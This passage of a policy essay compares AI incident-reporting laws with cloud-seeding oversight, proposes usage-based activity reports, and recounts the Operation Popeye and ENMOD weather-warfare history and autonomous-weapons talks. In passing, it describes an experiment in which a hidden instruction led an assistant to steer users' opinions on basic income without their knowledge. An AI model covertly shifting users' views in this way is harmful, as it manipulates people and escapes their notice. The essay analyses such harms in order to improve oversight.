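| When | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, then follow-up reports | Auditor by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
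| Which facts | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | The same | Set by Commission guidance | Model, harm, chain of events, response, cause | None specified |
| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | National regulators | The EU's AI Office | The company's auditor and board |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | The same from 2028, and a list of large developers | No required publication of incidents | Summaries of some safety documents | No required publication of audits |
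| Penalty | Up to $1 million, large developers only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | Set by each country | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the underlying law | None |

Congress could still override the state laws. The White House has proposed a national framework that would do so, although AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) listed it in July as not yet enacted. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's separate standard as in tension with that effort. California and New York already let their regulators accept a federal reporting rule at least as strict as their own. A developer using that option would still have to send a copy of each report to New York, but not to California.

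### Old faults in the new rules

Federal auditors found in 2026 that the cloud-seeding register had vague forms, missing reports, little checking, a penalty officials had never imposed and definitions that did not fit newer technology. The reporting requirements in the two state AI laws are even vaguer. Neither requires a developer to report the model's name or version, the number of people affected or what the company did next. Cloud seeders made fewer mistakes on their shorter forms, so brevity has some value, but an official with only a short description may be unable to tell whether two companies have had the same failure. New York's office can require more, including information that emerges after an incident, and the EU code already requires much of this.

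California has to review every incident report it receives from a developer. That is an improvement on NOAA, whose staff do not assess the substance of seeding reports. However, SB 53 does not give the reviewing office the power to inspect a company's systems, so it may have only the company's account to go on. Article 73 of the EU AI Act is stronger. National regulators have to act within seven days, and a provider may not first alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause, so investigators can still rerun it.

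Missing reports are harder to detect for AI incidents than for cloud-seeding flights. A flight leaves traces in airport records and contracts, but an incident inside a company may be known only to its staff. Suppose a state's developers together have an average of two reportable incidents a year. The state would receive no reports in about 14% of years if they reported every incident, and in about 37% if they reported half. A single year without reports is therefore weak evidence of whether developers are complying.

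California and New York both have ways to reduce the problem. Members of the public can report incidents. In California they do so through a confidential portal, which the Office of Emergency Services describes on its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. California's SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they reveal that their company has broken the law, for instance by not reporting. Legislators removed contractors from this protection. Officials can use New York's register to see which large companies must report, and a company that fails to register can be liable for $1,000 a day.

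Large developers must also submit regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are closer to activity reports, and they are due every three months by default, so officials can notice when one is late. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and notify the state, while in New York the office has to agree to the change.

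The penalties are much larger than the $10,000 fine in the seeding law, and the state does not have to prove that a company knowingly broke the rules. But although both laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, they allow penalties for failing to report only against developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, California's maximum of $1 million is 0.002% of a year's sales, while the EU's maximum of 3% is $1.5 billion. The EU's fine is the better deterrent if the Commission is willing to impose it, and NOAA's experience suggests that this willingness matters at least as much as the size of the fine.

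### A threshold that developers can pass under

The definition of a frontier model may already be out of date. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the company clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning, which the state laws also count.

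California's SB 53 requires reports only on incidents involving frontier models. If one of the smaller Claude models caused a catastrophe, the law would encourage but not require Anthropic to report it, even though Anthropic's larger models may bring the company under the law. The reporting forms for cloud seeding have the same problem with solar geoengineering.

A threshold based on computing power will keep getting weaker as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, so its threshold would cover new models with that performance for only about two more years.

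According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and it took public comments until June 2026. It must also consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. At present they mostly can't, because only the developer knows exactly how much computing it used. The department can only recommend changes, so the threshold will stay where it is until the Legislature acts. Even so, a yearly review gives the definitions a better chance of staying current than NOAA's forms have had.

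### Harm without an incident

Incident-reporting laws are unsuitable for diffuse harm because someone has to notice an event and connect it to an AI system before there is anything to report. Better forms and higher fines would not change this. Article 73 of the EU AI Act explicitly requires a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider therefore has to do much of the attribution itself, and it has an interest in not finding a link.

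California's definition of a catastrophe also excludes harm that accumulates over separate incidents. The earlier example of a compensation fund supposed that chatbots caused 1,800 suicides a year. Those deaths would not count because they would happen one at a time. A cyberattack that seriously injured 51 people in one day would count if a model carried it out without human oversight.

When an AI influences opinions, even an attentive user sees no incident to report. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose assistant had the hidden instruction about basic income could not have known that others were receiving remarks on the same subject. A teacher whose class does slightly worse after the school adopts an AI tutor is in the same position.

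*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a broader definition, which includes events that could have caused harm but did not. It draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identifies seven choices that designers have to make:

- the purpose of the system
- who submits and receives reports
- which types of incident count
- whether harm must already have occurred
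- how regulators enforce reporting
- whether reporters can stay anonymous
- what happens after a report

Reports of near misses would help investigators find dangerous faults sooner, but a near miss is still an event that somebody has to recognise.

Doctors can sometimes detect a drug's rare side effect by pooling many reports of suspected cases, and psychiatrists might do the same for chatbots. But the totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many people use each product. If psychiatrists report 40 suspected cases for a chatbot with 100 million users and 10 for one with 5 million, the reported rates are 0.4 and 2 per million users, so the second chatbot's rate is five times as high. Incident reports provide the number of cases, and an activity report would provide the number of users.

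### What an activity report would contain

Any company whose AI product had enough users would have to file an activity report on a fixed schedule. The number of users is a better trigger for this duty than computing power, because diffuse harm depends on how many people a system reaches. A companion app built on a small model could affect more teenagers than a frontier model that only engineers use.

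To let other people measure effects, each report would need at least these entries:

- the model versions in use, with a lasting identifier for each
- the date of every change to the model, its standing instructions or its safety filters
- the number of active users each month, by region and age group
- how the company introduced each change, including whether it chose the first users at random
- what data researchers can apply to see, and on what terms

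SB 53 already requires developers to publish a transparency report, including the release date and intended uses, for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified" version. Large developers decide what counts as substantial and explain this in their safety frameworks. The hidden instruction in the basic-income experiment changed what users read without changing the model, so a company might never have to disclose such an instruction.

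Researchers could use the update dates and user numbers together to detect harm. Suppose that 40% of teenagers in one group of regions use a chatbot and 10% in another, and that an update raises hospital visits for self-harm by 20% among users. Visits would rise by 8% in the first group and 2% in the second, starting on a date the researchers would know. If teenagers make 500 such visits per 100,000 a year, researchers would need about 2 million teenagers in each group, observed for a year before the update and a year after, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

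If the update raised visits by only 5%, researchers would need about 29 million teenagers in each group, more than the United States has. Activity reports could therefore reveal a large harm but miss smaller ones that still matter. This calculation also leaves out ordinary differences between regions, which would increase the numbers needed. Places where many teenagers use chatbots may differ in other ways that change over the same two years. A company could remove much of the doubt about what caused a change in visits by introducing the update first in regions chosen at random, so the report should include how the company introduced it.

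Without regional user numbers, researchers would have to guess which places were more exposed to AI. With figures for each product, they could distinguish the effects of a change to one company's chatbot from those of a general rise in AI use, unless two companies released updates in the same week.

Totals alone cannot answer some questions, such as whether an assistant leans to one side on a policy. To study that, researchers need either a sample of conversations or the means to run the version in use at the time. The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial model. It lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, but this rule covers a chatbot only if the chatbot qualifies as one of those services. Researchers studying AI could work inside a secure system and take out only their results.

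### Incident databases and outside assessors

Without a reporting duty, the public depends on what journalists find and what companies volunteer. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025 and most risk management remains voluntary.

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, had recorded more than 1,000 incidents by 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development uses software to find incidents in news articles for its own monitor. Both depend largely on the press, so they record dramatic cases in countries with active journalists much better than ordinary cases elsewhere.

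Comparing two incident databases gives a rough estimate of how many incidents they miss. Suppose one lists 300 incidents for a year, another lists 200, and 60 appear in both. The first contains 60 of the second's 200, or 30%. If it contains 30% of all incidents, there were about 1,000, of which the two databases together list 440. The true total is probably higher, because both draw on the news and so tend to list the same well-publicised cases. The method also cannot count harms that nobody recognised as incidents. The databases are useful for learning how AI systems fail, but a rise in their totals may only mean that reporters have become more interested in AI.

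Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and some other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of how they use the agreement were unclear. The agreement covers national security and public safety, so it would not apply to a chatbot's effect on its users' opinions or grades.

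Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outsiders can use these to follow how fast Anthropic is automating its research. But the measures concern development, so they would not help a researcher looking for effects on users.

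Outside assessors can see more than any published report shows. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays.

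METR's first results from Anthropic show how much limits on disclosure can matter. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

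METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what is missing, which readers of the cloud-seeding register cannot tell. They still have to trust METR on much of the reasoning.

Assessors with this access could study diffuse harm if a company included it in their scope. They could see which users received an update and when, and check whether signs of distress rose afterwards. The White House accord does not direct its auditors to do this. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the internal controls are to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", a standard a chatbot could meet while encouraging despair.

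### Objections to activity reports

Companies would object first that the reports reveal trade secrets. Most entries are not very secret, since users often notice when a model changes. User numbers by region are more sensitive because a rival could use them to plan its marketing. A regulator could receive the figures promptly and publish them several months later, when they would be less useful to competitors but just as useful to researchers. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish if they describe and justify the redaction where possible and keep the full text for five years. The same rule would suit activity reports, although the METR assessment shows that redactions can remove most of the useful evidence.

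Privacy is a more serious objection, but it applies mainly to conversations. A count of users in a region reveals little about any one of them, and the regulator could combine regions or age groups that contain fewer than, say, 100 users. Conversations reveal more because people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and removing a name from a long conversation may not conceal who wrote it. Secure access reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. A regulator could therefore require the counts first and decide separately on access to conversations. Many companies can only estimate users' ages, and making them check everyone's identity would create a new privacy problem, so they could report their estimates with the likely error.

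The cost of reporting should be modest for a large company, which already counts its users and records changes to its software. The burden would be greater for small firms, but a minimum number of users would exempt them. New York's law covers the government's costs by charging large developers for the office that oversees them. If 30 companies each filed a monthly report, the regulator would receive 360 a year, about six times as many as NOAA receives but only about seven a week. Software could reject incomplete reports before a person looked at them.

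The best-supported objection is that nobody would read the reports. Even some officials who needed NOAA's register did not know it existed. A similar register for AI could easily go unread if it were meant only for busy regulators. Publishing the counts in a form researchers can download would give the reports readers who have a reason to look for mistakes.

Even an unread report can become useful later. If doctors suspect in 2032 that a 2027 update harmed teenagers, they will need the dates and user numbers from 2027. The EU requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs for only six months unless another law sets a longer period. Monthly counts take up almost no space and contain no conversations, so a regulator could keep them indefinitely.

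## The treaty against hostile weather modification

When Congress passed the federal reporting law in 1971, the US Air Force was secretly seeding clouds over Southeast Asia. The law did not apply to those flights, because it covers only activities in the United States and exempts federal employees. Disclosure of the flights led to ENMOD, the UN convention against military or other hostile use of environmental modification techniques. A country that accuses another of breaking ENMOD has to prove most of what a flooded landowner would have to prove in court, and also that the purpose was hostile.

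### Operation Popeye

The secret programme, Operation Popeye, ran from March 1967 to 1972. It targeted the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads, mostly in Laos, that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the south. Crews flew from a base in Thailand each rainy season and released silver iodide and lead iodide. The planners wanted to extend the heavy rains by 30 to 45 days a year, so that soft roads, landslides and washed-out river crossings would hinder trucks. Officially the crews were on weather reconnaissance, and they did file weather reports.

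A press report of the time, *Weather Warfare In Southeast Asia*, says the Pentagon admitted to 2,602 missions and claimed to have raised local rainfall by up to 30%. *A Sleeping Giant?* (Jarose, 2024), a legal study of ENMOD, calls the results negligible. Neither view rests on a fair comparison, because Popeye was a military operation and not a randomised trial. The Pentagon's briefing to senators, published in the Senate hearings *Weather Modification* (1974), included a chart of total rainfall for June 1971 and another of "induced" rainfall. To calculate induced rainfall, officials had to estimate how much rain would have fallen without seeding, during a monsoon and over territory where they could hardly set out rain gauges.

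The phrase "up to 30%" also describes the best result, not the average. If seeding did nothing and rainfall in 20 separate areas typically differed from the forecast by 15%, the area that most exceeded its forecast would do so by about 28% on average, by chance alone.

The military effect was even harder to measure. The monsoon turns dirt roads to mud every year, and American aircraft were bombing the same roads, so a drop in truck traffic would not have shown how much seeding had contributed.

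### How the operation came out

Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War* traces the first disclosure to a column by the journalist Jack Anderson on 16 March 1971, four years after the flights began. Two members of Congress then wrote to the administration for ten months and learned nothing. Senator Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island waited three months before the Pentagon's research director told him that the information was classified. Pell published the letters, and he and 13 other senators proposed a ban on geophysical warfare and on research into it. In July 1972 the *New York Times* ran a longer account. That month the US government renounced the hostile use of climate modification, even if it became feasible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Environmental Modification Convention*.

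On 11 July 1973 the Senate adopted a later version of Pell's resolution, which asked the administration to negotiate a treaty and supplied a draft. The draft banned research as well as use, and it covered any attempt to increase or decrease rain as a weapon, however small the effect.

The administration did nothing visible for six months, so Pell held a hearing in January 1974. Herman Pollack of the State Department told him that the president had just ordered the Defense Department to study the subject. Pell called this "a no statement statement". Another witness was Pierre St.-Amand of the Naval Weapons Center at China Lake, California, where the Navy had developed the seeding programme. In November he testified for the defence in the Michigan hailstorm trial.

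Dennis Doolin, a Pentagon official, briefed the subcommittee on Popeye in a top-secret session on 20 March 1974, and the transcript became public two months later. A House subcommittee took up the subject that September (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Weather Modification as a Weapon of War*, 1974). According to Jarose, officials had by then privately concluded that changing the weather had limited military value and that giving up research on it would be no great loss.

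### From the Soviet draft to the identical drafts

The two governments opened talks in 1974. The Defense Department resisted giving up anything beyond weather manipulation, and in July Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, told the Soviet foreign minister that the United States could not accept a total ban. In August the Soviet Union surprised Washington by taking the matter to the United Nations.

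The Soviet draft would have banned developing techniques as well as using them. Its examples went far beyond weather and included drying up or flooding rivers and lakes, eroding soil and burning vegetation, all of which armies had done for centuries. The Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, added redirected hurricanes, holes in the ozone layer and melted ice caps, along with herbicides, which American forces had used heavily in Vietnam.

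American diplomats called this text "troublesome and unacceptable" and decided to counter it with one of their own. On 21 August 1975 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva. These drafts dropped the low-technology examples and added a threshold. Jarose traces the threshold's wording to the office of the US secretary of defense, which wanted to keep the ability to make fog or rain for tactical purposes.

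Other delegations negotiated for another year and won changes. The General Assembly approved the convention on 10 December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. The US Senate consented to it in 1979 by 98 votes to 0. ENMOD now has 78 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India, the United Kingdom and Ukraine.

### What each article does

Article I bans parties from changing the environment for a military or other hostile purpose so as to destroy, damage or injure another party, if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". It also bans them from helping anyone else to do so. Unlike the Senate's draft, the article does not ban research or development, and it does not protect countries that have not joined.

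Article II defines environmental modification techniques as any that use "the deliberate manipulation of natural processes" to change outer space or the Earth, including its living things, crust, waters and atmosphere. The negotiators also agreed on Understandings that give examples of what these techniques could cause, including earthquakes, tsunamis, an upset in a region's ecological balance, and changes in clouds, rainfall, storms, ocean currents or the ozone layer.

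Article III protects peaceful use and encourages parties to exchange scientific information about it. The treaty therefore allows the civilian cloud-seeding programmes that dozens of countries run.

**Article IV** obliges each party to prevent violations wherever it has control.

Under Article V, a party can ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a committee of experts, which establishes facts but does not vote on matters of substance. A party can also complain to the Security Council, which may investigate and decide what help other parties owe the victim.

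**The remaining articles** cover amendments, signature and the treaty's unlimited duration, and provide for conferences to review how it is working.

The Understandings, which the United Nations published with the treaty, define the terms of its threshold. "Widespread" means an area of several hundred square kilometres, and "long-lasting" means a period of months, or about a season. An effect is "severe" if it seriously or significantly disrupts or harms people's lives, a country's natural or economic resources, or its other assets. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, in *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, calls the Understandings an integral part of ENMOD, although the negotiators left them out of the treaty itself. Lawyers still disagree about how much legal weight they have.

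Any one of the three conditions is enough. In June 1977 governments adopted Additional Protocol I, an update to the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war. The protocol uses almost the same words but requires all three.

| | ENMOD | Additional Protocol I, Articles 35 and 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Widespread, long-lasting or severe | Widespread, long-term and severe |
| Duration | Months, or about a season | A decade or more |
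| Damage | Must actually occur | Intended or expected damage is enough |
| Side effects of ordinary weapons | Outside the ban | Within the ban |
| Protection | Other parties to the treaty | The natural environment |
| Application | War and peace | Armed conflict |

The difference between "or" and "and" is large. The protocol's negotiators thought the destruction of the French battlefields in the First World War fell below its threshold, whereas a single ruined growing season could be enough under ENMOD.

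The area condition is especially easy to meet with cloud seeding. The Idaho researchers' 20 minutes of seeding on 19 January 2017 added only a trace of snow, but over several times the area specified in the Understandings. Because a widespread effect can be harmless, a victim of seeding would find the requirement of destruction, damage or injury the hardest to meet.

Popeye would have been a borderline case. The Trail ran through an area much larger than several hundred square kilometres, and an extra 30 to 45 days of rain is close to what the Understandings mean by a season. Washed-out crossings would count as damage. But a complainant would have had to show that seeding had produced the rain, and the Pentagon's own figures were not enough to prove that.

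### A dead letter or a wider ban

Most lawyers who have written about ENMOD think it has almost no practical use. On their reading, it bans only using natural forces as weapons, such as artificial hurricanes and earthquakes, which nobody knows how to produce or aim. Emily Crawford called it a toothless tiger in 2019. Jozef Goldblat, a Polish diplomat, had argued in the 1970s and 1980s that the treaty banned methods no rational army would choose while permitting smaller ones that an army might use.

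Jarose argues that this reputation rests partly on scholars citing one another. One author cited Goldblat in 1989, a second cited that author in 1993, and a third cited the second in 2004. Jarose reads ENMOD as covering any method, however simple, of deliberately changing the environment for a hostile purpose, if the effects pass the threshold. Burning forests, poisoning water and breaking dams would count.

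The strongest evidence for this comes from the negotiations. Several delegations complained that the examples in the Understandings sounded like science fiction. The American delegate, Joseph Martin, replied that the negotiators had picked cases that would always break the treaty, so the list was not exhaustive. He also separated techniques meant to change the environment from weapons that damage it incidentally, a distinction that does not depend on how advanced a technique is. A Dutch delegate looked for hostile uses that the treaty would still allow and found only minor ones, such as making or clearing fog and diverting a creek near a border.

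There is also evidence against Jarose's reading. The preamble refers to new means of warfare and scientific advances. The two superpowers removed the old-fashioned examples from the Soviet draft, and other delegations asked for them back without success. Jarose's reading also means that the phrase "manipulation of natural processes" excludes very little, since almost any deliberate damage to a forest or river interrupts some natural process.

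The parties have done little to settle the question. Thirty-four of the 43 parties attended the first review conference in 1984, and they only reaffirmed the definition. The second conference was in 1992, after Iraqi forces had burned oil wells and polluted the sea during the Gulf War. Argentina called this a clear case of hostile environmental modification, although Iraq had never joined ENMOD. The 32 parties attending agreed that the hostile use of herbicides breaks the treaty if it upsets the ecological balance of a region and so causes effects above the threshold.

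Spraying plants from an aircraft is not futuristic, so this statement disproves the claim that ENMOD covers only exotic techniques. Its support for the rest of Jarose's argument is less clear. The conference relied on a single answer Martin gave about herbicides in 1976, and Canada's delegate complained that some governments wanted a treaty covering herbicides and future inventions but nothing in between. Those governments' position is hard to defend, but it shows that the parties had no general agreement on low-technology methods.

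No conference has since resolved the matter, and governments have rarely alleged a violation. In 2024 Jarose still described the first formal complaint as a future event.

### What an accuser would have to prove

The absence of complaints could mean that nobody has used the weather as a weapon since 1978, or that no victim could have made a case. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) lists the conditions of Article I: hostile purpose, harm to another party, and effects that pass the threshold. Proving any of these in a weather case requires first showing that somebody changed the weather.

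Suppose a country's cloud seeding near a border cuts its neighbour's rainfall by 10% for a season, over 20,000 square kilometres. The loss easily meets the figures for area and duration. But if the neighbour's rainfall normally varies by 20% from season to season, nearly a third of ordinary seasons are at least that dry. A weather model as good as the one in the Israel-4 experiment would reduce the unexplained variation to about 10.5%. Even then, and even if the neighbour knew its normal rainfall exactly, it would need about nine seasons of losses to have an 80% chance of detecting them.

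A complaining state would also have to show who modified the weather. Silver in the rainwater would be evidence of seeding, but the neighbour may have a seeding programme of its own, and so may a third country upwind.

No court in a seeding case has had to consider purpose. A plane seeding clouds to fill its own country's reservoirs carries the same flares as one seeding to ruin a neighboring country's harvest, and Article III protects the first. The difference lies in the orders and plans. Popeye's were secret, and its crews had a real weather job as cover. The world learned the purpose from a columnist, a newspaper and a persistent senator, not from rain gauges. A government without a free press or an inquisitive legislature might have kept the secret much longer.

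An accused government could more easily refute an exaggerated charge. If it were willing to publish its flight logs, it could clear itself, as meteorologists cleared Rainmaker of causing the Texas flood, but ENMOD does not require it to keep such logs.

If Jarose is right about low-technology damage, ENMOD would apply to cases where the cause is much easier to establish. The 2023 collapse of Ukraine's Kakhovka dam caused flooding that was easy to map, and Jarose puts the affected area at 7,300 square kilometres. The dispute is over who destroyed the dam and whether they meant to, so Jarose calls it a likely violation only if Russia did it deliberately. Jarose also cites the artificial islands China built on reefs in the South China Sea. China is clearly responsible for those, but Vietnam would have to show that the construction had deprived it of fish or other resources.

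Even proof might not be enough. The Security Council receives the complaints, and Russia and China can each veto its decisions. Jarose concludes that the council would take no decisive action against either, but argues that a treaty obligation still gives other governments firmer ground for protesting and for helping the victim. That is plausible for a broken dam but much less so for a dry season, because other governments would first have to be persuaded that a state had caused it.

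### Rules for autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons find, select and attack targets without further human intervention, and many now use AI to do it. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. On 21 November 2026, at a review conference in Geneva, they agreed to start developing rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that an expert group will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The governments put off deciding whether it will be binding until the drafting is finished.

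The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few can block the rest. The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and said the existing laws of war were sufficient. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and repeated its demand for "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

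Unlike people harmed by rain, the victims of such a weapon know that somebody has attacked them, and wreckage or a flight path will often show who. But they usually cannot tell whether a person chose the target. The same drone may let an operator approve each strike in one mode and attack on its own in another, and the wreckage may look identical either way. The evidence is in the software settings and the log of the operator's commands, which the attacker holds.

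This is closer to a chatbot lawsuit than to a seeding case, except that no judge can order an army to hand over its logs during a war. A treaty could require armies to keep these logs and show them to investigators afterwards. That would be a considerable improvement on ENMOD, which does not require its parties to record anything. Armies would object that logs reveal how their weapons work, and some would doubtless alter them. But a missing log could at least count against the government that was supposed to keep it.

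### How far the precedent reaches

ENMOD is an attractive precedent because governments agreed on it before most of the techniques existed. Poland's delegate welcomed the proposal in 1974 as a pre-emptive measure. But the governments that wrote the ban gave up very little. Popeye had not shown that rainmaking could win a battle, American officials had dismissed its military value, and the threshold allowed the small tactical uses that the Pentagon wanted to keep.

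Autonomous weapons, by contrast, are already a reality and are spreading fast, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). An army that gave them up while its enemy did not would expect to lose soldiers as a result. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chairs the expert group, warned in March 2026 that technology would overtake negotiators who waited. ENMOD's history suggests that it is already late for an easy ban.

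Some military uses of AI may still be early enough for a similar agreement. In November 2024 presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country was known to have handed that decision to a machine, and neither had an obvious reason to want to, so the promise, like ENMOD, required them to give up little. It would be far harder to check than ENMOD, because a government can change who or what makes the decision without building anything a satellite could see.

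It is also hard to know whether ENMOD has prevented anything. No government has admitted to using weather as a weapon since the treaty took effect, but governments had little reason to try, so the ban would appear to work even if it had no effect. The record therefore supports the claim that governments can agree early to a ban that requires them to give up little, but it is weak evidence about whether they would obey one that required a large sacrifice.

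The negotiators of an autonomous weapons treaty could still learn from ENMOD's drafting. If they copied its threshold of widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, they would exempt a weapon that wrongly killed one family at a time, however often it did so. If they left "meaningful human control" undefined, governments could disagree for decades over whether an operator with five seconds to cancel a strike is in control, as they have over what counts as an "environmental modification technique". If the treaty defined control as a duty, such as a minimum time for review or a named person who must approve each target, investigators could check logs for compliance.

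The 98 states sympathetic to binding rules could try to escape the consensus rule in Geneva by taking a treaty to the General Assembly, which adopted ENMOD by majority vote in 1976. But the two strongest military powers had written ENMOD's text. The United States and Russia could stay out of a treaty adopted over their objections, and it would bind only the countries that joined it.

ENMOD's weaknesses matter most for hostile uses of AI whose harms, like those of weather modification and unlike those of a drone, are diffuse and hard to attribute. If one government covertly used chatbots to turn another country's voters against an alliance, the victim would have to show that opinion had moved, that the chatbots had moved it and that a foreign government was behind them. Even a large randomised trial could miss a shift of half a point, and a country in the middle of an election has no control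 group. A treaty modelled on Article I, which requires actual damage, would almost never apply. If a treaty instead banned the covert operation itself, whatever its effect, investigators would only have to prove who ran the accounts and on whose orders.
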